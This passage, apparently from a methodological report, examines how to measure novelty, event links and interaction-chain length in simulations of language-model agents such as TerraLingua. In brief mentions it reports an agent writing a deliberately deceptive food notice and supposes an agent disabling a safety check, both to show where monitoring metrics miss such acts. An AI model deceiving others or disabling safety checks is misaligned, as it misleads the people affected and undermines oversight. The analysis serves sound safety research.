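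The same event can fit several types. In e3, A's food store falls and B's rises. An analyst can record both changes, only A's loss, or only B's gain. Chih-Chun Chen shows that all three are valid descriptions of a single rule execution. If the analyst recorded only B's gain, e3 might look like B picking up food from the ground. The formal method avoids this by including the rule in the type, so the same gain through two different rules counts as two types.

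Language-model agents have no such list of rules. The nearest equivalent is the action or tool the agent used, which works well for a food transfer but badly for speech. A promise, a threat and a greeting can all go through the same "send message" tool, so a person or a model has to read the text to tell them apart.

Writing out a complex event type in full is also often impractical, as Chih-Chun Chen acknowledges, and the purpose of the simulation may be to discover its structure. The alternative is to define the type by an outcome, such as the average crime rate passing some threshold, and examine the events that led to it. In a world like TerraLingua, the outcome could be the loss of half the population within 50 steps. This method can detect a behaviour that nobody thought to define, provided the behaviour changes a number the researchers track.

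The analyst also has to decide whether agents who only read a post count as participants. The table includes only agents who act or are addressed, so it lists only A for e1. Counting readers would add B, and perhaps others who saw the offer and ignored it. Either rule is defensible, but group sizes won't be comparable if the analyst switches between them.

### Four kinds of link

The most reliable link between events is an explicit reply, where a message includes the identifier of the message it answers. Two events can also be linked because they share an object, such as a post or an artifact, or because one follows the other in time. A model observer can infer further links from the content. The table applies simple versions of the first three methods to the eight-event log, which has six true links.

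| Rule for linking | Links it gives | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reply | e1–e2, e4–e7 | 2 | 0 |
| Latest earlier event about the same post | e1–e2, e2–e5, e4–e7 | 2 | 1 |
| Event immediately before | All seven neighbouring pairs | 3 | 4 |
| Latest earlier event with an agent in common | All six true links | 6 | 0 |

Linking events by explicit replies produces no wrong links here, but it misses four. A hands over food because B replied, but a transfer of food normally has no "in reply to" field. D's request to A is also not a reply to anything A said to D, because B told D about the offer.

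A shared object can link events even when none is a reply to another. B's message to D in e5 is about A's offer, so the second rule links it to B's earlier reply, but the true cause was receiving the food. Widening the object from "the offer" to "food" would fix this, but it would also link many unrelated events in a world where everyone needs food. The rule works better for artifacts if the log includes reads and gives each artifact a permanent identifier, because TerraLingua's agents can rename the artifacts they find.

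Time order is essential for ruling out links, since no event can respond to a later one, but it is weak evidence that a link exists. Linking neighbouring events turns the two true chains into a single chain of eight. Even ruling out links requires knowing how the simulator handles time. At step 3 of one TerraLingua run, an agent called being11 announced that it was taking "another 5 energy" from being14, and being14 announced that it was taking energy in self-defence. Messages arrive one step after they are sent, so being14 must have been responding to something before being11's announcement, as the word "another" also suggests.

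The last rule in the table recovers every true link, but only because each agent in this log does one thing at a time. If A and C had exchanged a remark about the weather between e5 and e6, the rule would have linked it back to C's note and forward to D's request, joining two unrelated chains.

Using a model to infer links is the most flexible method. For each new artifact, *TerraLingua*'s observer uses what was available to the maker at the time, including the maker's memory, observations and reasoning, to infer which existing artifacts influenced it. Influence means explicit reuse, modification or a direct conceptual reference, so an artifact that summarises several others counts as a descendant of each. A model could use the same kind of evidence to connect D's request with the rota, a link that no reply field would record.

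Agents that share a language model may also write similar things independently. One energy-sharing plan can seem to derive from another even when neither author had seen the other's work. A reasonable safeguard is to accept an inferred link only if the earlier text, or something derived from it, was in the later author's prompt. TerraLingua's INERT condition, where artifacts are invisible, could help estimate how often the model inferring the links is wrong. Any link it infers there between artifacts by different agents must either reflect influence through messages or be a mistake.

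A team can test a link by repeating a single decision. To find out whether B's message led D to ask for food, the team would sample the model's choice 20 times from D's saved prompt and 20 times from a copy without the message or any notes about it. If D asked for food 15 times with the message and 14 times without it, hunger would be the more likely explanation. At 40 calls per link, this test is practical only for the most important links in a long run.

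### The coding scheme is part of the measurement

The eight events have six types, and a new type is still appearing at e8. If everything said counts as "speech", there are only two types, with seven speech events and one transfer, and no new type appears after e3. An analyst could instead make the topic part of the type, so that a food offer and C's note no longer match. With enough detail, each of the eight events would have its own type, and the run would seem to produce something new every time.

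This problem predates language models. Groß and McMullin (2002), in *The Creation of Novelty in Artificial Chemistries*, distinguish a simulation's full detailed state from the coarser description that people use to study it. A set of "more or less arbitrary analysis rules" connects the two. Without those rules, they argue, nobody can decide whether a new detailed state is also new in the coarser description. A novelty score therefore depends on both the run and the coding scheme, so anyone reporting the score should include the scheme.

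Although the choice of scheme is arbitrary, some schemes are more useful than others. Chen and Hardoon (2010), in *Learning from multi-level behaviours in agent-based simulations*, counted behaviours at several levels in a simulation of the lining of the colon, then used the counts to predict whether tumours would form. By comparing the prediction errors from different sets of counts, they could estimate which behaviours and levels of detail were most informative. A team with language-model agents could similarly test, for example, which scheme's early counts best predict whether a population survives. That test would favour distinctions that matter for survival, which may not be the ones that matter for safety.

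### Whether two coders get the same events

A scheme is of little use if two people who apply it to the same log get different events. Suppose one coder assigns the types in the table, while another labels e2 and e6 as messages, since a reply and a request are both messages too. They match on six of the eight events, or 75%. Some matches would occur by chance, and a common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

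κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share expected if each coder assigned labels at random with the same overall frequencies. In this case, p_e is 11/64, or about 0.17, so κ is about 0.70. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The two coders would agree perfectly under the two-type scheme because a reply and a message are both speech, so high agreement doesn't prove that a scheme is informative. The raw percentage of agreement can also be misleading when one type dominates. A coder who labelled all eight events as speech would match the correct labels on seven of them, or 88%, but kappa would be 0.

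The same problem is worse for links. Eight events make 28 pairs, of which only six are true links, so a coder who found no links would still label about 79% of the pairs correctly. Coders should also compare where they split the log into events, since they can't compare labels for events that only one of them recognised.

*TerraLingua* has its observer assign tags and then audit them against the raw log. The audit can catch slips, but if the model misinterprets a tag such as "altruism" when assigning it, it will probably repeat the error in the audit. An independent person or a different model, working from the same written definitions, would be a better check.

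### Fixing the scheme before the runs

Because so many schemes are defensible, an analyst who chooses one after seeing the results can easily report a difference that arose by chance. Suppose two versions of a world do not differ, and an analyst compares them under ten independent schemes, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference by accident. The chance that at least one scheme shows a difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Schemes applied to the same log overlap, so the real figure would probably be lower, but still well above 5%.

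The usual remedy is to develop the scheme on pilot runs and then stop changing it. *TerraLingua*, for example, built its labels and rating scales from early exploratory runs and finalized them before the systematic analysis. Those early runs should not count as evidence, because the scheme was designed around what happened in them.

A fixed scheme may have no label for the new behaviour a team most wants to find. If Baker and colleagues had fixed a list of strategies after their agents learned to use ramps, box-riding would not have been on it. The scheme therefore needs an "other" type from the start, with a written description of each event that goes into it. If "other" fills up with events of the same kind, the team can add a type for them, but it then has to recode every run it wants to compare, including the baselines, which is possible only if it has kept the raw log.

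## Measuring novelty

Novelty is how much something differs from the repertoire, meaning everything of the same kind that has already appeared in the run. Researchers have measured it by counting first occurrences, computing distances from earlier items, tracking what stays in use, or having a language model score it. These methods can rank the same runs differently, so whether a simulation "kept producing new behaviour" can depend on which one was used.

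### Counting first occurrences

The simplest method treats an event as new if no earlier event in the run had its type. If D(n) is the number of distinct types among the first n events, the share of new events is D(n)/n. The eight-event log scores 6/8 with its original types and 2/8 when everything said is given the single type "speech". The calculation uses only a typed log and takes little enough computation to repeat at every step.

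The share almost always falls as a run goes on, because common types turn up early and then repeat. Heaps' law, which linguists know from counting the distinct words in a text, describes how D(n) typically grows:

D(n) = K · n^b

K is a constant and b is normally between 0 and 1. If b is 1, new types keep arriving at a steady rate. If b is 0.5, a log has to be four times as long to contain twice as many types. b is a fairer measure than the share of new events for comparing a short run with a long one, because it describes the whole curve.

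Eight events are far too few to estimate b, but they show how strongly it depends on the coding. With K set to 1, the original types give b ≈ 0.86 and the coarse ones give b ≈ 0.33. Extended to 8,000 events, the first curve predicts about 2,300 types and the second about 20, even though the coarse scheme has only two. A closed list of types can't follow Heaps' law for long, so the law is useful only if the scheme can keep gaining types, for example when an analyst adds one because the "other" category has grown too large.

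The curve can also rise without the agents inventing anything. Suppose each event is an independent draw from a fixed stock of a million kinds of behaviour, a few of them common and most of them rare. New kinds would keep appearing for a very long time, even though nothing in the run had made them possible. A language model acquires a stock like this in training.

One check is to shuffle the order of the events many times and plot the average curve for the shuffled logs. If the events are independent draws, the real curve should look like a typical shuffled one. If the agents' earlier activity opened up new kinds of behaviour, the real curve should stay below the shuffled average for much of the run and catch up at the end. An early famine when the agents only foraged would produce the same dip, so the analyst would still have to check which types appeared late.

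In the Swarm Chemistry simulation, swarms of different kinds of moving particles form larger patterns, which can repair themselves and interact with one another (*Swarm Systems as a Platform for Open-Ended Evolutionary Dynamics*, 2024). Sayama (2018), in *Seeking Open-Ended Evolution in Swarm Chemistry II*, ran an evolutionary version ten times longer than earlier work had, with software that automatically collected the objects that formed. The dynamics tended to settle into a stable state after an initial transient period, yet the software still gathered a huge collection of spontaneously evolved objects. Because a system that has largely settled can still yield a large collection, an analyst should plot new types against time rather than report only how many there were.

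Sayama also found that the amount of disturbance in the environment substantially affected the evolutionary trends, so the same system might develop differently under other conditions. However, most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity, according to earlier work by Stanley cited in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025).

### Distance from earlier behaviour

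Counting treats a slightly unusual food offer and the first declaration of war as equally new if each gets its own type. A distance measure grades the difference instead. The usual formula comes from novelty search, a method that Lehman and Stanley devised for evolving robot controllers. It rewards a robot for behaving differently from earlier robots, not for getting closer to a goal:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

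Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k items closest to x. In novelty search, they come from both an archive of earlier individuals and the current population (*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, 2020). For monitoring a simulation, the archive would be everything logged before x.

Suppose three earlier items have positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and k is 2. A new item at 10 is 8 and 9 away from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores their average, 8.5. If another item then appears at 10.5, its nearest neighbours are at 10 and 2, and it scores 4.5. A third new item at 10.2 scores only 0.25. The second item's score is still fairly high because only one of its two nearest neighbours is close. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single odd precedent, but it also lets many near-copies of a new behaviour keep scoring as novel. A small k suits an analyst who mainly wants to catch first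 appearances.

The result depends on how the analyst turns a behaviour into a position. According to *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022), Lehman and Stanley described each robot in a maze by its end point, measured straight-line distances between those points, and set k to 15. Two robots that took opposite routes to the same corner would therefore count as identical. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls this choice the most challenging part of novelty search. It also warns that the search becomes lost in unrestricted domains, where there are too many ways to be different.

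Texts can differ in almost unlimited ways. A common way to turn a text into a position is an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. Embeddings make it easy to apply the formula to messages and artifacts without a list of types. But they also reflect topic, style and language, in proportions that nobody chose for measuring novelty. "Share food with everyone" and "share food with no one" may be close together, while a greeting may be further from its rhyming version. A team can calibrate the distances by writing ten paraphrases of one notice and measuring how far apart they are. Novelty scores no higher than those distances probably reflect only wording.

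Distances also shrink as the repertoire grows. *General Subpopulation Framework and Taming the Conflict Inside Populations* (2019) notes that a bigger archive has less space between its points and takes longer to search. If items are scattered evenly through a space of d dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest one falls in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of items. Having ten times as many items reduces this distance by 90% in one dimension, but by only about 21% in ten dimensions. A fixed threshold for "novel" therefore becomes harder to reach as a run goes on, even if the agents explore as widely as before.

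### What stays in use

A behaviour that agents keep using has probably been useful to them, but one that no agent repeats may be a mistake. Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard based "evolutionary activity", a measure of simulated evolution, on this idea. A component of the system, such as a species, has a score that grows for as long as the component stays in use. The measure then subtracts the score the component would have reached without natural selection.

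Standish, in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, applies the measure to Ecolab, a simulated ecology whose species grow, compete and mutate. Let nᵢ(s) be the population of species i at time s. Let mᵢ(s) be the population of its counterpart in a "neutral shadow", a copy of the simulation with selection switched off. The activity of species i by time t is then:

aᵢ(t) = Σ max(0, nᵢ(s) − mᵢ(s)), summed over every time s up to t

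Standish builds the shadow by taking the real species' population changes at each step and assigning them to the shadow species in random order. If one species gained five members and another lost three, the second species' shadow might get the gain and the first's might get the loss. Over time, each shadow species behaves like an average one, so a real species gets credit only when it does better than its shadow.

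Some species will do that by luck, so the measure needs a threshold. Bedau and his colleagues plotted the distribution of activity in the real and shadow populations and put the threshold where the two curves crossed. In Ecolab, they crossed at 50 individuals. The curves were nearly equal between 10 and 50, so a species could easily have reached that range by chance. Standish had previously used an arbitrary cut-off of 10, which would have included many of these species.

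The number of species that newly cross the threshold, divided by the number of species present, gives "new activity". Combining this figure with diversity (the number of species) and mean activity gives four classes:

| Class | Diversity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive evolution | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| 2. Unbounded but uncreative | Bounded | Unbounded | Zero |
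| 3. Bounded and creative | Bounded | Bounded | Positive |
| 4. Unbounded and creative | Unbounded | Positive | Positive |

Ecolab's behaviour depended on its mutation rate. At low rates, the system became stable after losing the species that couldn't survive, and activity then kept growing although nothing new was arriving. At high rates, species turned over constantly, but none lasted long enough to build up activity. This turnover would score very high on a count of first occurrences but scores close to zero on evolutionary activity. At intermediate rates, successful newcomers roughly balanced extinctions.

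Bedau applied the statistics to several artificial systems, including Tierra, and none reached class 4, although the fossil record since the Cambrian did. But Standish points out that the continents were breaking apart during much of that time. He estimates that splitting one supercontinent into six equal, isolated parts would raise diversity by a factor of 6^0.7, or about 3.5, without any change in how evolution works. Diversity in a simulated town could likewise grow only because its agents had spread out into separate groups.

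Nobody can observe "unbounded" growth in a finite run. When Standish gave Ecolab a spatial layout, diversity rose for a while, then settled at a higher level than in the non-spatial version. An observer who stopped during the rise might have reported class 4. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) argues that even a correct label has limited value because it doesn't explain how the system came to be open-ended.

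For language-model agents, the components could be artifacts and the population count could be the number of agents who read or revise an artifact at each step. Suppose five artifacts receive ten reads per step between them, or two each on average. A food map that three agents read at every step for 20 steps would earn (3 − 2) × 20 = 20 units of activity. A greeting that one agent read at each step would earn nothing. (A real shadow would fluctuate around the average of two, which is why the threshold is still necessary.)

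Selection is difficult to switch off. In TerraLingua, an agent reads a text by stepping onto its cell, so a dull note beside a food source could attract more readers than a brilliant one in an empty corner. If the shadow redistributed reads at random, the reads that the dull note gained from its location would be wrongly attributed to its content. A better shadow would keep the locations and visits the same and shuffle which text was in which location. Even this would miss some effects, because a useful text may cause agents to come back.

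Later researchers have used persistence as a filter. The MODES toolbox, a set of measures for evolving systems that Dolson and colleagues published in 2019, includes one. According to Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, the filter measures how many generations an organism has persisted. An analyst can apply such a filter first and then count or score only what passes. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* lists MODES among the more comprehensive approaches to measuring diversity, complexity and evolvability.

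Agents in TerraLingua live for at most 100 steps, which gives a natural cut-off for testing whether an artifact has reached a new generation. Any agent that reads an artifact more than 100 steps after its creation must have been born after the artifact was made. The test has to use reads, because an artifact with an unlimited lifespan stays on the grid even if no agent reads it.

The main disadvantage for safety work is delay, because no artifact could pass the filter until 100 steps after it appeared. A harmful act that happened only once would never pass. If an agent disabled a safety check on its only attempt, evolutionary activity would give that act almost no weight.

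### Scores from a language model

A language model can compare meanings without a list of types or a distance formula. *TerraLingua* uses its model observer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score every artifact for novelty. At each step, the observer receives the names, texts and scores of all earlier artifacts, along with the new artifacts. It rates each new one from 0 to 5, and the team averages five separate ratings.

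Under the instructions, the observer must give 0 to any artifact that repeats an earlier theme or structure, or that belongs to an existing pattern or purpose, even if the wording is different. A 3 is for a meaningfully distinct but still generic idea, and a 5 is for a completely new direction with no meaningful overlap with earlier themes. The strict rule for 0 may be why most artifacts in every condition scored 0. Each score is the average of five ratings, which can be 0 only if all five are, so the observer was consistent about most artifacts.

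Among the published examples, a note from step 4 claiming control of an area scored 4.8, an "energy sharing hub" from step 23 scored 4, and a reminder to record hazards scored 0.4. A dying agent's farewell at step 208 ("The journey was short") scored 4.2, just below the range that *TerraLingua* calls high novelty.

| Condition | Scores above 3 and up to 4.2 | Scores above 4.2 | Average lifetime of the population, in steps |
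|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 0.19% | 0.21% | 1,671 |
| CREATIVE | 0.21% | 0.19% | 108 |
| ABUNDANCE | 0.53% | 1.06% | 419 |
| ARTIFACT COST | 0.78% | 0.98% | Plotted only |
| INERT | Plotted only | 0.12% | 2,251 |

The share of highly novel artifacts was five times as high in ABUNDANCE as in CORE. The score compares each artifact with a repertoire that grows throughout the run, so the longer a population lives, the more existing artifacts a new one has to differ from. The fivefold difference therefore does not show that plentiful food makes agents five times as inventive.

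Heaps' law gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Suppose that the first artifact of each kind scores high, every later one scores 0, and the number of kinds grows as the square root of the number of artifacts. About 3.2% of the first 1,000 artifacts will score high, compared with 1% of the first 10,000. The longer run looks less than a third as novel, even though the agents' inventiveness followed the same curve throughout.

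INERT had both the longest-lived populations and the lowest share, which fits this explanation. *TerraLingua* attributes the low share to agents being unable to see and recombine earlier artifacts. Both causes could contribute. An artifact can also be new to the agent that made it but not to the observer. If two INERT agents independently invented a bulletin board, the observer would give the second a low score even though its maker had never seen the first.

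CREATIVE seems to contradict the explanation, since its populations died soonest and its share was no higher than CORE's. But that share depends on very few artifacts. With 20 founders, 9.62 artifacts per agent and few births, a CREATIVE run would produce about 190 artifacts, or roughly 960 across five runs. A share of 0.19% is then about two artifacts, and a different judgement on two more would have doubled it.

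A fairer comparison would cut every run off after the same number of artifacts, or plot the cumulative number of high scores against the number of artifacts produced so far. Neither requires the observer to score anything again.

Another problem is that the observer compares new artifacts only with those from earlier steps, not with each other. If ten agents wrote the same manifesto at the same step, all ten could score 5. At step 0 there is nothing earlier to compare with, which is presumably why "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5. Scoring artifacts from the same step one at a time in random order, and comparing each with those already scored, would fix this problem.

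Giving the observer its earlier scores could carry errors forward. If it wrongly scored the first shared rulebook 0, it might later infer from that score that rulebooks were already familiar.

The more serious limitation for safety is that the observer receives an artifact's name and text but not its maker's reasoning. The agent behind FoodWarning1 wrote an ordinary-looking notice to deceive others. Food notices were already common in these worlds, so a scorer with only the text would probably have rated its novelty low, even if it was the first deliberate lie in the run. The team also tags agents' behaviour separately, which can catch such a case. A novelty score for actions would need to include the context and, where the log has it, the reasoning.

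### Noise and learnability

Random noise gets high scores on several of these measures. A string of 16 random letters has about 4 × 10²² possible values, so each new string is almost certain to be a first occurrence. An embedding may also place it far from any sensible text. AI researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after a learning program that seeks out whatever it can't predict and so keeps watching a television showing static. In a language-model simulation, the equivalent might be garbled output, invented words, or a model that switches to another language.

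Hughes and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, deal with noise by requiring that a system's output be learnable as well as novel. They imagine an observer that reads artifacts in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be its prediction error on artifact T after reading the first t artifacts, and let E denote an average over chance. The output is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ such that:

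E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In other words, if the observer stops reading at any point, there is always something less predictable further ahead. The output is learnable if, for every T and every t < t′ < T:

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means that reading more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended, for that observer, if it meets both conditions. They also give a version in terms of compression, which replaces prediction error with the number of bits the observer needs to encode an artifact. The following invented figures use bits:

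| Source of the artifacts | Artifact 1,000, after reading 100 | Artifact 2,000, after reading 100 | Artifact 1,000, after reading 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents building on earlier work | 400 | 520 | 310 |
| Noise from one fixed source | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Noise from a source that keeps changing | 400 | 520 | 400 |

In the first row, later artifacts are harder to predict, but reading more of the history helps. Fixed noise eventually fails on novelty because once the observer has learned how often each symbol appears, the only uncertainty left is chance, which doesn't grow. Noise that keeps changing, like a television switched to a random channel every so often, can remain surprising, but it fails on learnability because earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

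A team could approximate this test with a language model that assigns probabilities to text. They would give the model the first 100 artifacts from a run, measure how many bits it needs to encode artifact 1,000, and then repeat the measurement with the first 900 artifacts. Hughes and colleagues suggest human ratings, language-model judges and a model trained continuously on the artifacts as other options. In their position paper, they argue from examples and do not compute these errors for a real system.

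The strict conditions would be hard for any real log to meet, since they have to hold at every point, and one unhelpful artifact could break learnability. Hughes and colleagues therefore propose a weaker version, in which reading more must rarely make prediction worse:

P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ

Here δ is a small probability. The averages in the original version are also hard to estimate, because they require many runs of the same system and a long simulation may have only a few. No finite log can show that something less predictable will always come later, so the paper's definition allows a system to be open-ended up to a time horizon. The paper's example is AdA, an agent that learns from 25 billion possible task variants. The paper puts AdA's horizon at about one month of training, when novelty starts to plateau.

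The choice of observer also affects the result. Hughes and colleagues compare three observers of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, an engineering student finds them both new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace may find nothing new. A model that has read about thousands of treaties is closer to the alien, so it may see nothing new when agents sign their first one. The model can also wrongly fail a learnable run. If 900 artifacts exceed what it can process at once, or it uses long inputs poorly, the extra history won't help and the run will look like noise. Teams should therefore use the same observer for every run they compare, and first test it on artifacts whose history they know.

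*TerraLingua* takes another approach to noise. It requires persistence, deeper lineages and rising complexity alongside novelty, and concludes that the high scores in ABUNDANCE and ARTIFACT COST reflect "noisier generation" rather than accumulated culture. Its complexity score combines the rarity of an artifact's words, its size after compression, the depth of its grammar, and its surprisal under GPT-2 medium, an older language model. For a text of N tokens, surprisal is:

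−(1/N) · Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

CORE averaged 0.68 on the combined score, compared with 0.63 for ABUNDANCE and 0.60 for ARTIFACT COST. The shallower lineages in ABUNDANCE are reasonable evidence that agents there built less on earlier work. The complexity scores are weaker evidence that the extra novelty was noise. Random text is hard to compress and has high surprisal, so it should have raised at least two of the four components. The lower scores fit short, plain, unconnected notes better.

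Late in one TerraLingua run, the declarations of independence included a Chinese phrase meaning "Free from the constraints of orders and commands". *TerraLingua* presents it as an example of how different linguistic norms can emerge when communities conflict. It could also have been a slip by a multilingual model. Researchers could use the learnability condition to distinguish the two by testing whether an observer that has seen the phrase better predicts what the same group writes next, and whether the improvement disappears for groups that never read it.

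## Measuring the length of interaction chains

An interaction chain is a path through the graph of linked events, in which each event is a response to or an effect of the one before it. Its length is the number of events on the path. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt propose measuring the average length, which depends on what counts as a link and how the analyst counts branching chains. Either choice can change the result severalfold.

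### One log, four averages

The eight-event log has one chain of six events and one of two, so its true mean chain length is 4. An analyst who doesn't know the true links would get a different number from each of the simple rules.

| Rule for linking | Lengths of the chains | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| True causal links | 6, 2 | 4 |
| Event immediately before | 8 | 8 |
| Latest earlier event about the same post | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 |
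| Explicit reply | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 |

The agents did the same things in all four rows, so a mean chain length has no meaning unless the analyst reports the link rule with it. The analyst should also state how unlinked events were treated, since dropping the chains of length one would raise the last figure from 1.33 to 2.

In a log without branches, the mean chain length is the number of events divided by the number of chains, so each missed link lowers it by splitting a chain in two. Suppose 1,000 events form 250 chains, with 750 links and a mean length of 4. If the model inferring the links missed one in ten, the log would appear to contain 325 chains with a mean length of about 3.1. Two runs can differ by that much merely because the model was better at inferring links in one kind of conversation than another.

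The mean also tends to hide rare long chains. If a log has 999 isolated events and one chain of 200 events, the mean length is 1.2. This problem is realistic because most activity triggers nothing further. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) studied about a billion cases of someone introducing a link on Twitter. It cites earlier work in which over 99% of such cascades (a cascade is everything that descends from one starting event) ended within a single generation. "Viral hits" occurred at a rate closer to one in a million.

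One remedy is to average over events instead of chains, counting for each event the length of the chain it belongs to. This average is about 34 for the log with the chain of 200 and 5 for the eight-event log. The longest chain and the full distribution of lengths are also worth reporting, since a safety team will usually care most about the exceptional case.

### Depth, size and breadth

When several agents respond to the same event, the chain branches and three more numbers become useful. Total size is the number of events across all branches, including the first event. Maximum depth is the number of links between the first event and the most distant one, so an unbranched chain of six events has a depth of five. Breadth is the largest number of events at any one depth.

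If a post attracts five direct replies, the cascade has a size of 6, a depth of 1 and a breadth of 5. It contains five chains of two events each, so the mean chain length is 2. With 1,000 direct replies the mean would still be 2, so the cascade would look like a major event if measured only by size but trivial if measured only by length.

Events can also have several causes, as when an agent writes a guide that draws on three earlier notes. Counting every path then becomes unworkable. If ten rounds have two events each, and every event responds to both events in the previous round, these 20 events contain 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different paths from the first round to the last. The mean length over all paths would mostly describe the most densely linked part of the log.

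A simpler method gives each event x one number, the length of the longest chain that ends there:

L(x) = 1 + the largest L among the events that x responds to

L is 1 for an event that responds to nothing. A program can calculate L for every event in a single pass through the log in time order. In the eight-event log, L runs from 1 to 6 along one chain and from 1 to 2 along the other, so its maximum is 6 and its mean is 3. This mean differs from the other "average lengths" for the same log, so the formula belongs in the report as well.

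### Structural virality

Goel and colleagues wanted to distinguish spread over many generations from a broadcast, where most people get something from the same source. Maximum depth can mislead because one long branch makes a broadcast look deep. Suppose a post draws 100 direct replies, and one of them starts a back-and-forth of ten more comments. The maximum depth is 11, although 100 of the 110 comments are direct replies. The average depth of 1.5 describes this thread better.

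But average depth fails in the opposite case. Suppose a message passes through 11 agents in a line and the last of them sends it to 99 others. The average depth is now 11.4, even though one agent's broadcast accounts for most of the spread. To deal with both cases, Goel and colleagues use the average distance between all pairs of events, an index that chemists had used to describe molecules. They call it structural virality. For a cascade T with n events:

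ν(T) = (1 / (n(n − 1))) · Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the number of links on the shortest path between events i and j. A line of six events has five pairs at distance 1, four at 2, three at 3, two at 4 and one at 5. These distances add up to 35 over 15 pairs, so the score is 2.33. (The formula counts each pair twice, but so does its divisor.) A star of six events, meaning one post with five direct replies, has five pairs at distance 1 and ten at distance 2, so its score is 25/15, or 1.67. A line's score grows with its length, but a star's score stays below 2 however many replies it has.

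Both of the 110-comment examples score about 2.9, close to a pure broadcast. This suits a study of popularity, but it hides a difference that is important when looking for long chains of influence. In one example, nearly every agent answered the original post, while in the other, nearly every agent received something that had already passed through 11 others.

The reason is that the formula ignores where the cascade began, an objection that *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) raises. A worked example in *Conspiracy vs science* (2020) has six events, a depth of 2 and a score of 2.13. A quite different cascade has the same score:

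| Cascade of six events | Depth | Breadth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post with five direct replies | 1 | 5 | 1.67 |
| A post with two replies, one of which draws two more and the other one more | 2 | 3 | 2.13 |
| A line of four events, the last of which draws two replies | 4 | 2 | 2.13 |
| A line of six events | 5 | 1 | 2.33 |

*Go viral or go broadcast?* proposes an alternative that follows the direction of spread. The measure averages the distance from each event to all its descendants, then adds up these averages. The two middle rows of the table score 3.6 and 7.7 on it.

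Structural virality is still useful alongside size, because the two are only loosely related. Goel and colleagues found a generally low correlation between them on Twitter. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports no clear relationship for posts on the Chinese network Weibo, but a positive one for citations of physics papers. In *Conspiracy vs science*, two discussions of 150 events each had structural virality scores of 3.28 in a science community and 7.49 in a conspiracy community.

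A high score doesn't require coordination. *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (2020) derives the average score for a branching process, a model in which each event produces further events by chance. The prediction matched two collections of real cascades reasonably well. A team could fit the same kind of model to its own log and look for chains much longer than chance reposting would produce.

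### Paths that respect time

If every link joins an earlier event to a later one, every path through the events runs forward in time. An analyst loses this guarantee by merging the events into a network of agents, with a line between any two who interacted. Suppose B messaged D at step 5 and A told B about some food at step 10. The network contains the route A–B–D, but A's news could not have reached D through B's message, because B sent it before hearing the news.

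A network that combines interactions over time can contain paths much longer than any conversation. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) connected two agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, if either had ever replied to the other. The two agents furthest apart in the main network were 41 links from each other, yet no comment in the data was more than five replies below a post. The 41-link path is not a conversation of 41 turns, because it combines replies from unrelated threads in any order. *TerraLingua*'s social network likewise adds up interactions over a whole run, and can put agents who never lived at the same time in one community. This method is reasonable for finding communities, but it can't measure the length of interaction chains.

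A path is time-respecting if each agent on it received something before taking the next action. Messages in TerraLingua take one step to arrive, so a chain carried only by messages can gain at most one event per step, or 100 events in a 100-step run.

For information to travel along a chain, the interactions must happen in the right order and each agent must retain the information until it meets the next. If B were a TerraLingua agent and A's news had dropped out of B's note to itself before B met D, the path would be broken even though the meetings happened in the right order. An analyst can check for this in the saved prompts.

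### Lineage depth in TerraLingua

Artifacts also form chains, called lineages, which connect an artifact to the earlier ones that influenced it. A lineage's depth is the length of its longest line of ancestors. In one CORE run of TerraLingua, notes about first encounters led to shared project ideas, then to a formal protocol for sharing energy and a "master plan" that also used other agents' maps of food.

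*TerraLingua* builds these lineages from links that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, inferred with a confidence of at least 0.7. The deepest lineage in each run had an average depth of 175 in CORE and 102 in ABUNDANCE. The team interprets the difference as a sign that CORE's agents accumulated more culture.

But CORE's populations also lived about four times as long, which gave their lineages more time to grow. Dividing each average depth by the average lifetime gives a rough correction:

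| Condition | Average maximum depth | Average lifetime, in steps | Depth per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LONG MEMORY | 200 | 755 | 0.26 |
| CORE | 175 | 1,671 | 0.10 |
| NO MOTIVATION | 152 | 1,590 | 0.10 |
| ABUNDANCE | 102 | 419 | 0.24 |
| INERT | 51 | 2,251 | 0.02 |

The correction reverses the order of CORE and ABUNDANCE. LONG MEMORY has the deepest lineages both before and after the correction, which fits poorly with the team's view that extending agents' memory did not improve cultural development.

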